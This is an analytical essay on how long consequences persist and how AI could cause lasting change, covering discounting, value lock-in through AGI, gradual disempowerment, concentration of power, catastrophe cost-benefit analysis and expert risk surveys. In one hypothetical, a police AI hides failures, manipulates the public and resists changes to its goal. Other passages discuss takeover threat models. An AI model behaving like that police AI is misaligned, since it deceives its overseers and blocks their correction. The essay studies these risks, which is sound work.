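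The choice of discount rate can therefore determine whether duration matters before anyone examines the evidence about it. Ord accepts the usual reasons for discounting money, which are that people can invest it and that those who receive it later will probably be richer and benefit less from each dollar. He argues that these reasons do not apply to value itself, and he does not discount it. Whether future people should count as much as present ones is a separate ethical question.

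Some economists also discount because the people who would benefit may no longer exist. That adjustment is reasonable, but *r* may already include it. An analyst who counts the chance of human extinction both as a way for the state to end and as part of the discount rate reduces the total twice for the same danger.

### Where a single rate goes wrong

If the rate is constant, a regime that has survived for 200 years is as likely to fall next year as one that took power yesterday. This is often unrealistic. A new government may be weak until it controls the army and the courts, while an old one may face a crisis whenever a leader dies. If the rate were 1 percent a year for the first 50 years and 0.1 percent after that, the average duration would be about 650 years, compared with 100 at a constant 1 percent, and the chance of surviving a century would be 58 percent instead of 37.

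Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect even if the true rate never changes. Suppose there are even odds that a regime's rate of ending is 10 percent or 0.1 percent a year. Its expected duration is the average of 10 years and 1,000 years, which is 505 years. Averaging the two rates instead gives about 5 percent a year, which wrongly implies a duration of 20 years. If the regime is still in power after a century, it almost certainly has the lower rate, so an observer should expect it to last about another 1,000 years. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney makes the general point that survival is evidence of a low rate, so the rate people should use falls over time.

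The model must also account for the chance that the same state would have come about anyway. Ord notes that if one scientist had not made a discovery, another would usually have made it later, so the first discovery brings only a temporary benefit. He thinks the agricultural revolution was probably inevitable, because it began independently in at least five parts of the world. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once and may have been more contingent.

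Suppose a state ends at a yearly rate *r* and, without the action, would arrive at a yearly rate *q*. The action makes a difference until the state ends or would have arrived anyway, which takes 1/(*r* + *q*) years on average. For example, a reform that lasts 1,000 years on average, but that someone else would have introduced after an average of 50 years, makes a difference for only about 48 years. It has very high persistence but a contingency of about 5 percent. Someone deciding whether to campaign for the reform should use the 48-year figure, though the full 1,000 years may matter more to people who will live under it.

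A small chance of extreme persistence can account for most of a consequence's expected duration. Suppose a new institution has a 99 percent chance of being an ordinary one, which lasts 10 years on average, and a 1 percent chance of being one that lasts 100,000 years on average. Its expected duration is about 1,010 years, and 99 percent of that comes from the 1 percent chance. If the chance of extreme persistence were really 0.1 percent, the expected duration would fall to about 110 years. Few people could tell which probability was right. Reporting the chances of lasting at least 10, 100 and 1,000 years is therefore more informative than giving only the average.

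Historical evidence could help with the estimates. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad reviews persistence studies, in which social scientists look for lasting effects of past events, and finds that such effects are surprisingly rare. About half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences between the most and least affected areas in measures such as population, poverty and consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Other studies did find lasting effects, linking the African slave trade to lower trust and weaker economies in the regions it hit hardest, and the introduction of the plough to a sharper division of labor between men and women. Thorstad considers many of these findings controversial, and notes that most of the events also had very large effects at the time.

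The comparison between heavily and lightly bombed areas is better evidence than the recovery of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Without the bombs, the two cities might have kept growing, so a return to their old size does not prove that they caught up with where they would have been. But even this comparison is weak evidence about conditions that people actively maintain. Residents of a bombed city want to rebuild it and nothing prevents them, whereas a regime can use its power to stop people from removing it. Thorstad's examples are a good reason to start with a fairly high *r* for most events, and to ask for a specific mechanism before accepting a very low *r*.

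Thorstad also separates the chance of a lasting effect from the ability to tell whether it will be good. The Roman destruction of Carthage changed Western history, but it is hard even now to say whether the change was for the better. When people know so little, the possible good and bad effects largely cancel out in the expected value, even if the actual effects are enormous.

### Tarsney's epistemic challenge

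Tarsney asks whether this kind of ignorance defeats longtermism. The far future may be enormous, but it gets harder to predict the further ahead people look. If their ability to predict and influence it shrinks faster than its potential value grows, near-term effects should decide most choices, even for someone who cares equally about all generations. Tarsney thinks ignorance is a bigger obstacle than lack of power, because someone who knew the true probability of every outcome could almost certainly find some way to improve the far future.

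A lasting improvement depends on four conditions, and the challenge can apply to any of them. People must find a state that is much better than the alternative, and they must be able to make it more likely. The state must persist once it exists. The alternative must also persist if the attempt fails, since otherwise the world would soon reach the better state anyway. Tarsney focuses on the last two conditions and combines them into one rate, *r*, which covers both events that end the state and events that would have brought it about without help.

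The test case is a choice between two grants of $1 million. One pays for public health in poor countries and gives people 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other pays for work to reduce existential risks, and Tarsney counts only its benefits after the year 3022. To estimate the second grant's effect, Tarsney supposes that if all of humanity spent 1,000 years working only to reduce these risks, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. The grant buys about two trillionths of that labor, so it raises the chance of survival by 2 in 100 trillion. Tarsney considers this estimate far too pessimistic and chose it to make the test hard for longtermism.

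In the first model, people never leave the solar system, and civilization produces 6 billion years of healthy life each year, about as much as now. The expected benefit of the risk grant is almost exactly *v*/*r* multiplied by the tiny change in the chance of survival. It exceeds 10,000 years of healthy life only if *r* is below about 0.000000012 a year, which means civilization would have to last more than 80 million years on average. In the second model, people start settling other stars in 3022, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million people. The volume they can reach grows with the cube of time, so long survival is much more valuable, and the risk grant is better if *r* is below about 0.000135.

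| Assumptions | The risk grant is better if *r* is below | Average duration at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| People stay in the solar system, cautious estimates | 0.000000012 | 83 million years |
| People stay in the solar system, more hopeful estimates | 0.006 | 167 years |
| People settle other stars, cautious estimates | 0.000135 | 7,400 years |

The more optimistic estimates are that $1 million can reduce the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and that the solar system will one day support 100 times as much value as it does now. Together, these two changes relax the required rate by a factor of 500,000. The model therefore cannot show that persistence alone determines the result, because the threshold also depends heavily on guesses about what money can achieve, which are just as uncertain.

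Tarsney then argues against relying on single estimates. A 1 in 1,000 chance that people will settle other stars, combined with a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is as low as one in a million if they do, is enough to make the risk grant worth at least 47 times as much as the health grant in expectation. Adding small chances of faster travel and of vast computers that run happy simulated minds raises the figure to more than 100 billion.

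Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism still holds for someone who simply maximizes expected value. But it may depend on a tiny chance of making any difference, multiplied by tiny chances that the future is enormous and stable. Many people doubt that such small chances should decide what they do, and Tarsney calls the willingness to let them "fanaticism". The probabilities are also partly a matter of judgment. One reviewer put some of them as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considered overconfident but could not refute.

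Tarsney also concludes that people who want to influence the far future have a reason to prefer preventing extinction to reforming institutions or values, because later generations can undo a reform or introduce it themselves if the first attempt fails. In his view, people with this aim should probably think in thousands or millions of years instead of billions. With the second model and a rate of 1 in 100,000, nearly all the expected value arrives within the next one or two million years.

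These results are of little use for judging consequences that last for a few generations. Tarsney counts the risk grant's benefits only after 3022, so preventing a dictatorship that would have ruled from 2040 to 2340 would add nothing to the total. That suits a test of longtermism, but most decisions about long-lasting consequences depend on a more modest question, such as whether a regime's yearly chance of ending is closer to 10 percent or to 1 percent. There is also more evidence on that question, because we have many records of governments, laws and companies that lasted ten years or two hundred, and none of civilizations that lasted a million.

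## How AI could have consequences that last for generations

A change lasts for generations only if something stops people from reversing it. For their 2022 survey, Clarke and Whittlestone searched the literature on AI and society for four kinds of lasting impact. AI could change how likely a global catastrophe is, or how likely human extinction is. It could lock in important features of the world, for example by keeping a totalitarian regime in power for an extremely long time. It could also change humanity's path in some other lasting way, such as by eliminating all disease.

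These impacts would last for different reasons. Extinction is permanent, a locked-in regime lasts because its rulers maintain it, and a cure lasts because people remember how to make it and want to keep using it. A global catastrophe has lasting effects only if it leads to something people can't undo, such as a dictatorship that takes power in the chaos.

### Five routes to lasting change

The survey covers five areas: science, cooperation and conflict, power and inequality, the ways people form beliefs, and the values that guide humanity's future.

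In science, the largest effects would come from automating research, because people can copy software cheaply and run it day and night. The tools that help biologists find treatments could also help someone with little expertise make a dangerous pathogen. Regulators might respond too slowly, since they know less about new technology than the companies developing it and cannot match their salaries. A pandemic could then kill hundreds of millions of people. The least certain step is from a pandemic to effects that last for generations, because a society can lose many people and still look much the same a century later. Clarke and Whittlestone consider it very unclear whether faster science would do more good than harm in the long run, since it could also slow ageing or make catastrophic climate change less likely.

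Military AI could start a war by mistake. A state under pressure from its rivals might rely on a system that predicts attacks, the system might wrongly report that one was imminent, and officials with minutes to decide might launch nuclear weapons. Officials could refuse to act on an unconfirmed warning, but automation may leave them less time to check it. Clarke and Whittlestone think that on current trends, lasting harm is more likely than lasting benefit in this area, because AI that makes conflict worse attracts more investment than AI that could help states cooperate.

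Companies with more data, computing power and skilled staff can build better AI products, which bring in more customers and therefore more data and money. If AI also replaces most workers, income will go mainly to the people who own the AI, who could use that money to gain political power. The doubtful step in this argument is that great wealth would give them control over governments, which could break up the companies, tax them or spread their ownership more widely. The survey found many arguments that AI would increase inequality but little analysis of how long the increase would last.

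AI could also make it harder for people to agree on facts. Many groups might use AI that tailors its arguments to each listener, until people no longer trusted any source outside their own group. In a severe pandemic, a government might be unable to persuade people to follow health advice. Clarke and Whittlestone think low trust probably contributed to resistance to vaccines and masks during Covid-19. But people may learn to resist AI persuasion, as many learned to recognize spam, so the distrust might fade. The lasting harm would come mainly from another catastrophe that distrust had made worse.

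One example of how an AI's values could have lasting consequences is a police AI that developers train to reduce reported crime. It works well at first, so governments rely on it and train fewer human officers. As the system becomes more capable, it reduces reports by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Eventually it manipulates the public and resists any attempt to change its goal, since reported crime would rise if people took back control. Predictive policing already has a small version of the problem with the AI's goal, because its developers also aim to reduce reported crime instead of actual crime. Successfully resisting human control would be much harder, because victims, hospitals and insurers would still know about crimes, and the AI would have to deceive people who had their own evidence.

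### How AI could lock in values

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could lead to lock-in. William MacAskill summarizes their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). They define a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards. People more often use "lock-in" to mean that something has become very hard to change. If a dictator could easily rewrite the constitution but certainly never will, the constitution is locked in by the first definition but not by the second.

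Past rulers could not control the distant future because they died, later generations had different values, and nobody could build an institution that would reliably carry out a dead person's wishes. AGI might remove these limits. In the simplest version of the argument, one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants to make a constitution permanent. It would:

1. train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal
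2. let the AGI run the country, or require all military and police AI to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building AI that does not
3. store copies of the AGI in several places
4. reload the original from time to time, to check that later versions still have the same goal

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

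Storing the goal is the easiest part, because computers can copy a file exactly and detect any change in it. Suppose there are five copies, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being destroyed in a given year, and machines replace any lost copy before the next year begins. The chance of losing all five in the same year is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. The main danger is an event that destroys every copy at once. If the chance of a war destroying them all were 1 in 10,000 each year, the goal would survive for about 10,000 years on average, and extra copies within reach of the same war would not help.

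Applying the goal is harder. If the constitution protected "persons", the AGI might one day have to decide whether a computer simulation of a human mind was a person, which its designers may never have considered. The original would give the same answer each time someone reloaded it, but not necessarily the answer the founders would have wanted. The original would also have to judge later versions that had learned much more, and might not understand their reasoning.

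Developers do not yet have a reliable way to give an AI the goal they intend. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to lock in a particular constitution, but less of an obstacle to lock-in itself. An AGI with a slightly wrong goal might enforce it just as persistently, leaving the world stuck with values nobody chose.

Such a regime would also have to survive what ended earlier ones. The first two columns of the table follow Forethought, and the third gives a difficulty with each solution.

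| What ended or changed past regimes | How advanced AI might prevent it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler's death | Much longer lives, or an AI that imitates the ruler | The ruler or the imitation might change its mind |
| New generations with different values | Most new beings would be AI, with preferences that their designers chose | The designers might disagree or make mistakes |
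| Rebellion | Surveillance, and police AI that cannot be disloyal | All copies of the AI could share one flaw |
| New technology | Society eventually discovers almost everything it can | This might take a very long time |
| Disease, floods and droughts | Better forecasts and protection | A rare disaster could exceed the forecasts |
| Foreign rivals | World domination, treaties that AI enforces, or a lasting advantage for defenders | No country has ever dominated the whole world, and past defensive advantages were temporary |

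Foreign rivals may be the hardest to rule out. Japan's rulers largely eliminated firearms, and a social order led by the samurai lasted more than 200 years. After 1853, the threat of Western colonization forced Japan to adopt firearms again, along with many Western institutions. Clarke and Whittlestone use this case to show how competition can override a society's values. It also shows that a regime can last many generations without AI if its rivals leave it alone.

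Rulers would not need all of this technology at the start. If they could secure their power for 10 years, they might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40, a process Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity". With a 90 percent chance of success at each step, they would have a 48 percent chance of completing seven steps and ruling for 1,270 years. If they instead had a 90 percent chance of keeping power through each decade, their chance of ruling that long would be about 1 in 650,000. Lock-in escape velocity therefore requires rulers to keep halving their yearly risk of losing power. Better surveillance might halve it several times, but it would do little to prevent a split among the rulers.

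### Objections to lock-in

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality leads to stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson notes that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that software can last forever in principle but "consistently rots" in practice. The comparison with cities and firms is fairly weak, because their values change partly as new people replace old ones, which an unchanging AGI would prevent. The point about software is better, because a program can stay identical while the hardware and other programs it depends on change, and each repair might alter how it behaves.

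Hanson also objects that the argument assumes one power will take over the world. The only scenario in the book that seems able to produce this is a sudden, enormous jump in a single AI's abilities, which he considers unlikely. He adds that even a world government would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, which counts against permanent lock-in but not against a regime that lasts 300 years.

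Efforts to prevent lock-in could also cause it. In his book, MacAskill recommends a long period of reflection before humanity makes irreversible choices, and rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that an authority strong enough to enforce these measures could itself freeze the world's values. This is a problem for proposals to have a world government protect future choices, but less so for measures that limit power within existing states.

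Some supporters admit that the case is incomplete. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument about the importance of this century and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that narrowing the range of possible futures does not show whether the average future gets better or worse. For example, immortal people might learn from their mistakes and become much wiser. This affects how much people should fear lock-in, but not how long it would last.

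### Concentration of power

Until now, every ruler has needed the help of many people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states depend on their citizens to pay taxes, run the administration and serve in the army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can use their judgment when they apply a harsh law. If AI did these jobs, rulers would need much less cooperation and have less reason to treat people well.

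Governments that depend mainly on oil revenue can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing most citizens, and they tend to be less responsive to what citizens need. Profits from AI could have a similar effect. The comparison may understate the danger, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

One country could also gain power over all the others. Forethought suggests that if AI speeds up its own improvement, even a small lead could soon become a decisive one. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds that the leading country could make its advantage permanent by claiming unowned resources elsewhere in the solar system. These could provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, so the leader could outgrow its rivals without fighting them. But rivals would have strong reasons to copy or steal the technology, or to attack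 before they fell too far behind.

Power could also become concentrated through the legal system. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to write, interpret and enforce laws, and warns that legal doctrine could become more centralized and brittle. Today, a ruler who wants courts to interpret a law differently has to persuade or replace many judges. If every court relied on the same AI model, whoever controlled the model could change how all of them interpret the law at once. Kolt also thinks AI's ability to gather information and enforce rules could strengthen the rule of law in some ways, so the result depends heavily on who controls the systems.

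Some rulers would almost certainly try to make their values permanent, as others have in the past. Forethought gives the example of Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Other attempts failed quickly. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass a few years later. Mary's policy ended because her successor disagreed with it, but an AI with fixed goals could prevent that kind of reversal.

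### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive version, a superintelligence with harmful goals quickly causes extinction or irreversible decline. In the accumulative version, smaller harms from many AI systems gradually weaken society until it cannot recover from one more shock.

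Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative version with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and governments watch people constantly. Each of these problems might be manageable alone. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

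Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity going extinct or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as Covid-19 did. This explains why a collapse might reach every country, but not why it would be permanent. Survivors would still have knowledge, tools and good reasons to rebuild, so the accumulative argument needs a further reason why they would fail.

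Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual catastrophe that includes such a reason and does not require society to collapse. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and labor's share of GDP has stayed around 60 percent for more than a century. If AI became better and cheaper at most work, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that did not. Governments would face similar pressure from rival states.

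People who lost their jobs to AI would also lose the ability to strike and much of their power as consumers, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes. This loss of influence could be permanent, because people would need that influence to reverse it. Some remedies could make the problem worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could buy what they needed, but they would depend for that income on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

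The early stages might look like success, because people could become richer while they controlled a shrinking share of the economy. In one simplified model in the paper, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. People struggle to afford necessities only in the more extreme versions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of gradual disempowerment in which widespread AI use leads to job losses, and people then cannot afford to survive. The flowchart omits the case where people stay prosperous but lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI.

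In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes both gradual accounts for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. In Jedlička's reading, they describe societies that slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often fought over how to use new technology. The criticism is slightly unfair, since Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people might fail to coordinate. But resistance in both accounts mostly fails or leads to more control, and neither account shows that it would fail everywhere. Workers and voters would have many years to act while they still had power. Even so, Jedlička warns that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause severe social conflict before the technology exists.

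The stable labor share is evidence that human work remained important despite earlier machines. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines automated narrow tasks, so people could move to other work, whereas AI could compete with people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A large and lasting fall in labor's share would support their view of the economy, but it would not show that the change was irreversible, because governments might still be able to respond.

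### Lasting effects of present systems

Some of these mechanisms do not need AGI. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) points out that current problems such as surveillance and job automation could become more disruptive as AI improves. These problems could also make society more vulnerable to later dangers, or lock in unhelpful ways of thinking about AI while the field is still young.

Biased AI systems could entrench inequality through the data they create. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects people from a poor neighborhood, they earn less and gain less experience, and the next tool is trained on records that make them look like weaker candidates. Clarke and Whittlestone warn that such feedback could make cycles of inequality even harder to break.

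How long the effect lasts depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose that, without AI, half of an income gap between two groups passes from each generation to the next, and that biased AI systems raise this to 60 percent. After three generations, about 22 percent of the original gap would remain instead of 12.5 percent. AI would make the inequality last noticeably longer, but the gap would still shrink. It would be permanent only if the whole gap passed from each generation to the next.

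People can also correct biased systems once they notice them. Stix and Maas mention the public reaction against discriminatory algorithms in the United Kingdom's visa process and a law on the use of AI in job interviews. These cases suggest that visible bias is often unlikely to become locked in. Bias that nobody measures, or that officials build into many connected systems, would be harder to remove.

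Products that need large amounts of personal data could change what people expect to keep private. A phone or home assistant may work better if it records more, so people accept the recording, and their children grow up thinking it is normal. Voters who do not expect privacy may see little reason to protect it by law. There is some evidence that surveillance changes behavior. Kasirzadeh cites a 2024 study by Murray and colleagues that found self-censorship in several societies and linked it to AI surveillance. But this does not show that people would keep censoring themselves after the surveillance ended, or that their children would. Some people react to a loss of freedom by resisting it, which could strengthen the expectation of privacy.

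Surveillance tools could have the most lasting effects if they helped a government stay in power. China has used facial recognition to monitor Uighurs and other minorities, and Kasirzadeh notes that democracies have also misused surveillance, as when Greek authorities hacked the phones of opposition politicians. Such tools can help a government find organizers before a protest grows, which makes a popular uprising less likely to succeed. It is unclear how much longer this keeps a government in power.

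Today's tools also leave a regime with important weaknesses. A camera can identify a protester, but human police officers still have to make the arrest, and they can refuse. Generals and close advisers can organize a coup, sometimes with access to the same surveillance data as the ruler. The ruler will also die, and a successor may govern differently. Today's surveillance may therefore protect a government better from its citizens than from its own members.

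Current tools could help a regime last for generations even if they only protect it until better ones arrive. If cameras and phone monitoring helped a government survive for another 15 years, it might still be in power when police robots and more capable AI became available. It could then use them to replace officers who might have refused its orders.

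## How severity and uncertainty are weighed

Two officials can agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is and how long its effects would last, and still disagree about whether to work on preventing it before fixing a faulty benefits algorithm. They may differ on whose losses count, or on how to act on a probability that nobody can measure.

Most comparisons start from expected loss, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. If AI has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive, the expected loss is

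0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million deaths.

An expected toll of 80 million deaths is more than the number of people who die from all causes in a typical year. A war with an even chance of killing 160 million people would have the same expected toll. The figure isn't a prediction, because in this example either everyone dies or nobody does. It also doesn't count people who have not yet been born.

### Counting future generations

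Longtermists usually also count the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. A stable population of 8 billion with 80-year lifespans has 100 million births a year, so the total depends mostly on how long humanity would otherwise have survived.

| Who counts | Lives lost through extinction | Expected loss at a 1 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 80 million |
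| Also everyone born in the next 1,000 years | 108 billion | 1.08 billion |
| Also everyone born in the next million years | About 100 trillion | About 1 trillion |
| Also everyone ever born, discounted at 3 percent a year | About 11.3 billion | About 113 million |

Someone who accepts the third row would consider a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction worse than a disaster certain to kill 100 million people but leave humanity's future intact. At the discount rate in the last row, everyone born later counts, in total, for less than half as much as the people now alive.

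Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* sets out three premises that the longtermist total depends on: the future population will probably be enormous, its members' lives will be good on average, and a future with more good lives is better. Many people reject the last premise, since someone who is never born does not miss anything. They can still worry about a dictatorship that lasts for centuries, because people would be born under it and suffer. For them, extinction and lock-in may be equally permanent, but lock-in would do far more harm to later generations.

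David Thorstad, the philosopher who reviewed the persistence studies, has an objection that applies even if every future life counts fully. If extinction is likely in this century, it may be just as likely in the next one, and then humanity's future is probably short. Let *v* be the value of a century that humanity survives and *r* the chance of extinction in each century. The expected value of the future is

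*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

Halving this century's risk from 10 percent to 5 percent raises that value from 9*v* to 9.5*v*. Halving it from 1 percent to 0.5 percent raises the value from 99*v* to 99.5*v*. In both cases the gain is 0.5*v*, the value of half a century of human life, which is large but not astronomical.

Longtermists reply that humanity may be living through a "time of perils" and that the risk will fall if people survive it. If it fell to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, halving this century's 10 percent risk would be worth 500 centuries of human life instead of half a century. The dispute is therefore about whether anything would reduce the risk that far and keep it there. Settling other planets might help, and so might an AI that prevented later disasters, though one with that much control could also lock in bad values. Thorstad's objection seriously weakens the claim that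 the stakes are astronomical, but it does not affect the estimate of 80 million expected deaths among people now alive.

Shulman and Thornley add that a government counting trillions of unborn people would have to make enormous sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on slightly dangerous technologies, build sealed colonies whose residents trained to restart civilization, and cut pensions and medical care to pay for it all. Voters would not keep such a government in office. A longtermist can answer that people may consider extinction especially bad without being willing to do whatever it takes to prevent it. This answer works only for longtermists who weigh the future against other duties rather than simply adding up lives.

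### What governments should pay for people now alive

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Toby Ord estimates the risk over the next 100 years at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley use these estimates to calculate a total risk of at least 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent per decade. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

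They then apply the cost-benefit method that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution:

1. A ten-year program of vaccines, pathogen monitoring, nuclear arms control and AI safety research would cost less than $400 billion. They think it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the program would save at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
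3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit came after ten years, a discount rate of 7 percent would reduce it to $646 billion.
5. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were alive in 2025, so the program would be worth about $517 billion to them alone.

These assumptions are mostly cautious. Under the assumptions they consider better (a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

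The reduction in risk is the least certain number. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine all the ways the world might be, given the evidence, and to judge whether the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. Their claim seems plausible, but it is a judgment. On the cautious assumptions, the program is not worthwhile for Americans now alive if it reduces the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points.

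Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, a small part of the total cost. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. By their cautious method, the benefit to Americans now alive would justify spending $10 billion if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe in the decade by about 1 in 50,000.

They give longtermism a limited role. Some measures, such as refuges where people could survive and rebuild after a collapse, would do little for most people now alive. They argue that governments should fund these as far as citizens are willing to pay for them, and that longtermists can try to persuade citizens to pay more.

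### Priority for the worst off and for known harms

Cost-benefit analysis starts from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. Rich people can pay more, so a government that applied the method worldwide without adjustment would put a lower price on a life in a poor country. But many people think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

A government might have to choose between saving 500 hospital patients whom a faulty algorithm would send home untreated and lowering the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10 million. The second option saves 800 lives in expectation, so it has the lower expected loss. Someone might still choose the patients because they are poor and ill, because the rescue will certainly work, or because the government runs the hospital and is responsible for its mistakes.

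Priority for the worst off supports this choice less than it first appears, because extinction would also kill poor and ill people, and a child who died in it would lose almost a whole life. Certainty is a better reason, because officials can count the 500 patients, while the figure of 1 in 10 million is a guess. If the true figure were 1 in 20 million, the expected number of lives saved would fall to 400. But a government that always preferred certain benefits would never pay for flood defenses against a rare storm. The argument from responsibility doesn't depend on numbers, though it also applies to governments that fund or license the development of dangerous AI.

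AlgorithmWatch warned in 2025 against treating AGI as inevitable. This is a good reason not to base today's budgets on the interests of trillions of hypothetical future people. It is a weaker reason to ignore a risk to people now alive, because a danger can be worth preventing even if it isn't inevitable. The warning also supports preventive work, which makes sense only if people can still change what happens.

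### What the survey answers mean

The largest set of estimates comes from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. They asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the answers do not give the chance of extinction alone. Different respondents saw different versions of the question.

| Question | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will future AI advances cause this outcome? | 5 percent | 16.2 percent |
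| Will it happen because people cannot control advanced AI? | 10 percent | 19.4 percent |
| Will future AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 5 percent | 14.4 percent |

A failure of control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so the second answer should be no higher than the first, but its median is twice as high. No respondent contradicted themselves, since nobody saw more than one version, but the gap is a sign that small changes in wording affect the numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower numbers after seeing the odds of other unlikely events.

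Expected loss depends on the mean probability, not the median. If every respondent's opinion deserves equal weight, the combined probability is the mean, 16.2 percent, which is more than three times the usually reported median of 5 percent. A minority with very high estimates strongly influences the mean, and they may know more than the others or may just be more alarmed.

Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. About 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

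The survey also shows that people can consider a problem serious without giving it priority. Just over half of respondents called the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want, very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Separately, 86 percent said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 73 percent said the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control people. Grace and colleagues could not tell whether these ratings reflected how likely respondents thought the problems were or how bad they thought they would be.

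Estimates depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University, asked nearly the same question before the event began, gave a median answer of 40 to 60 percent. People who attend a talk on existential risk are probably more worried about it than most, but AI researchers may not be ideal judges either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of them had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. Individual experts' estimates range from effectively zero (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99 percent (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

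### Hubinger's 10 percent

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, supported the warning and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan to keep a superintelligence under human control.

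Other well-known estimates sound similar but concern different events. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has given a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, and called 10 percent "a not unreasonable estimate" after Hubinger's post, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. In Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 percent if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and lower if they take more precautions. Christiano thinks most people could die in a takeover, but some might survive.

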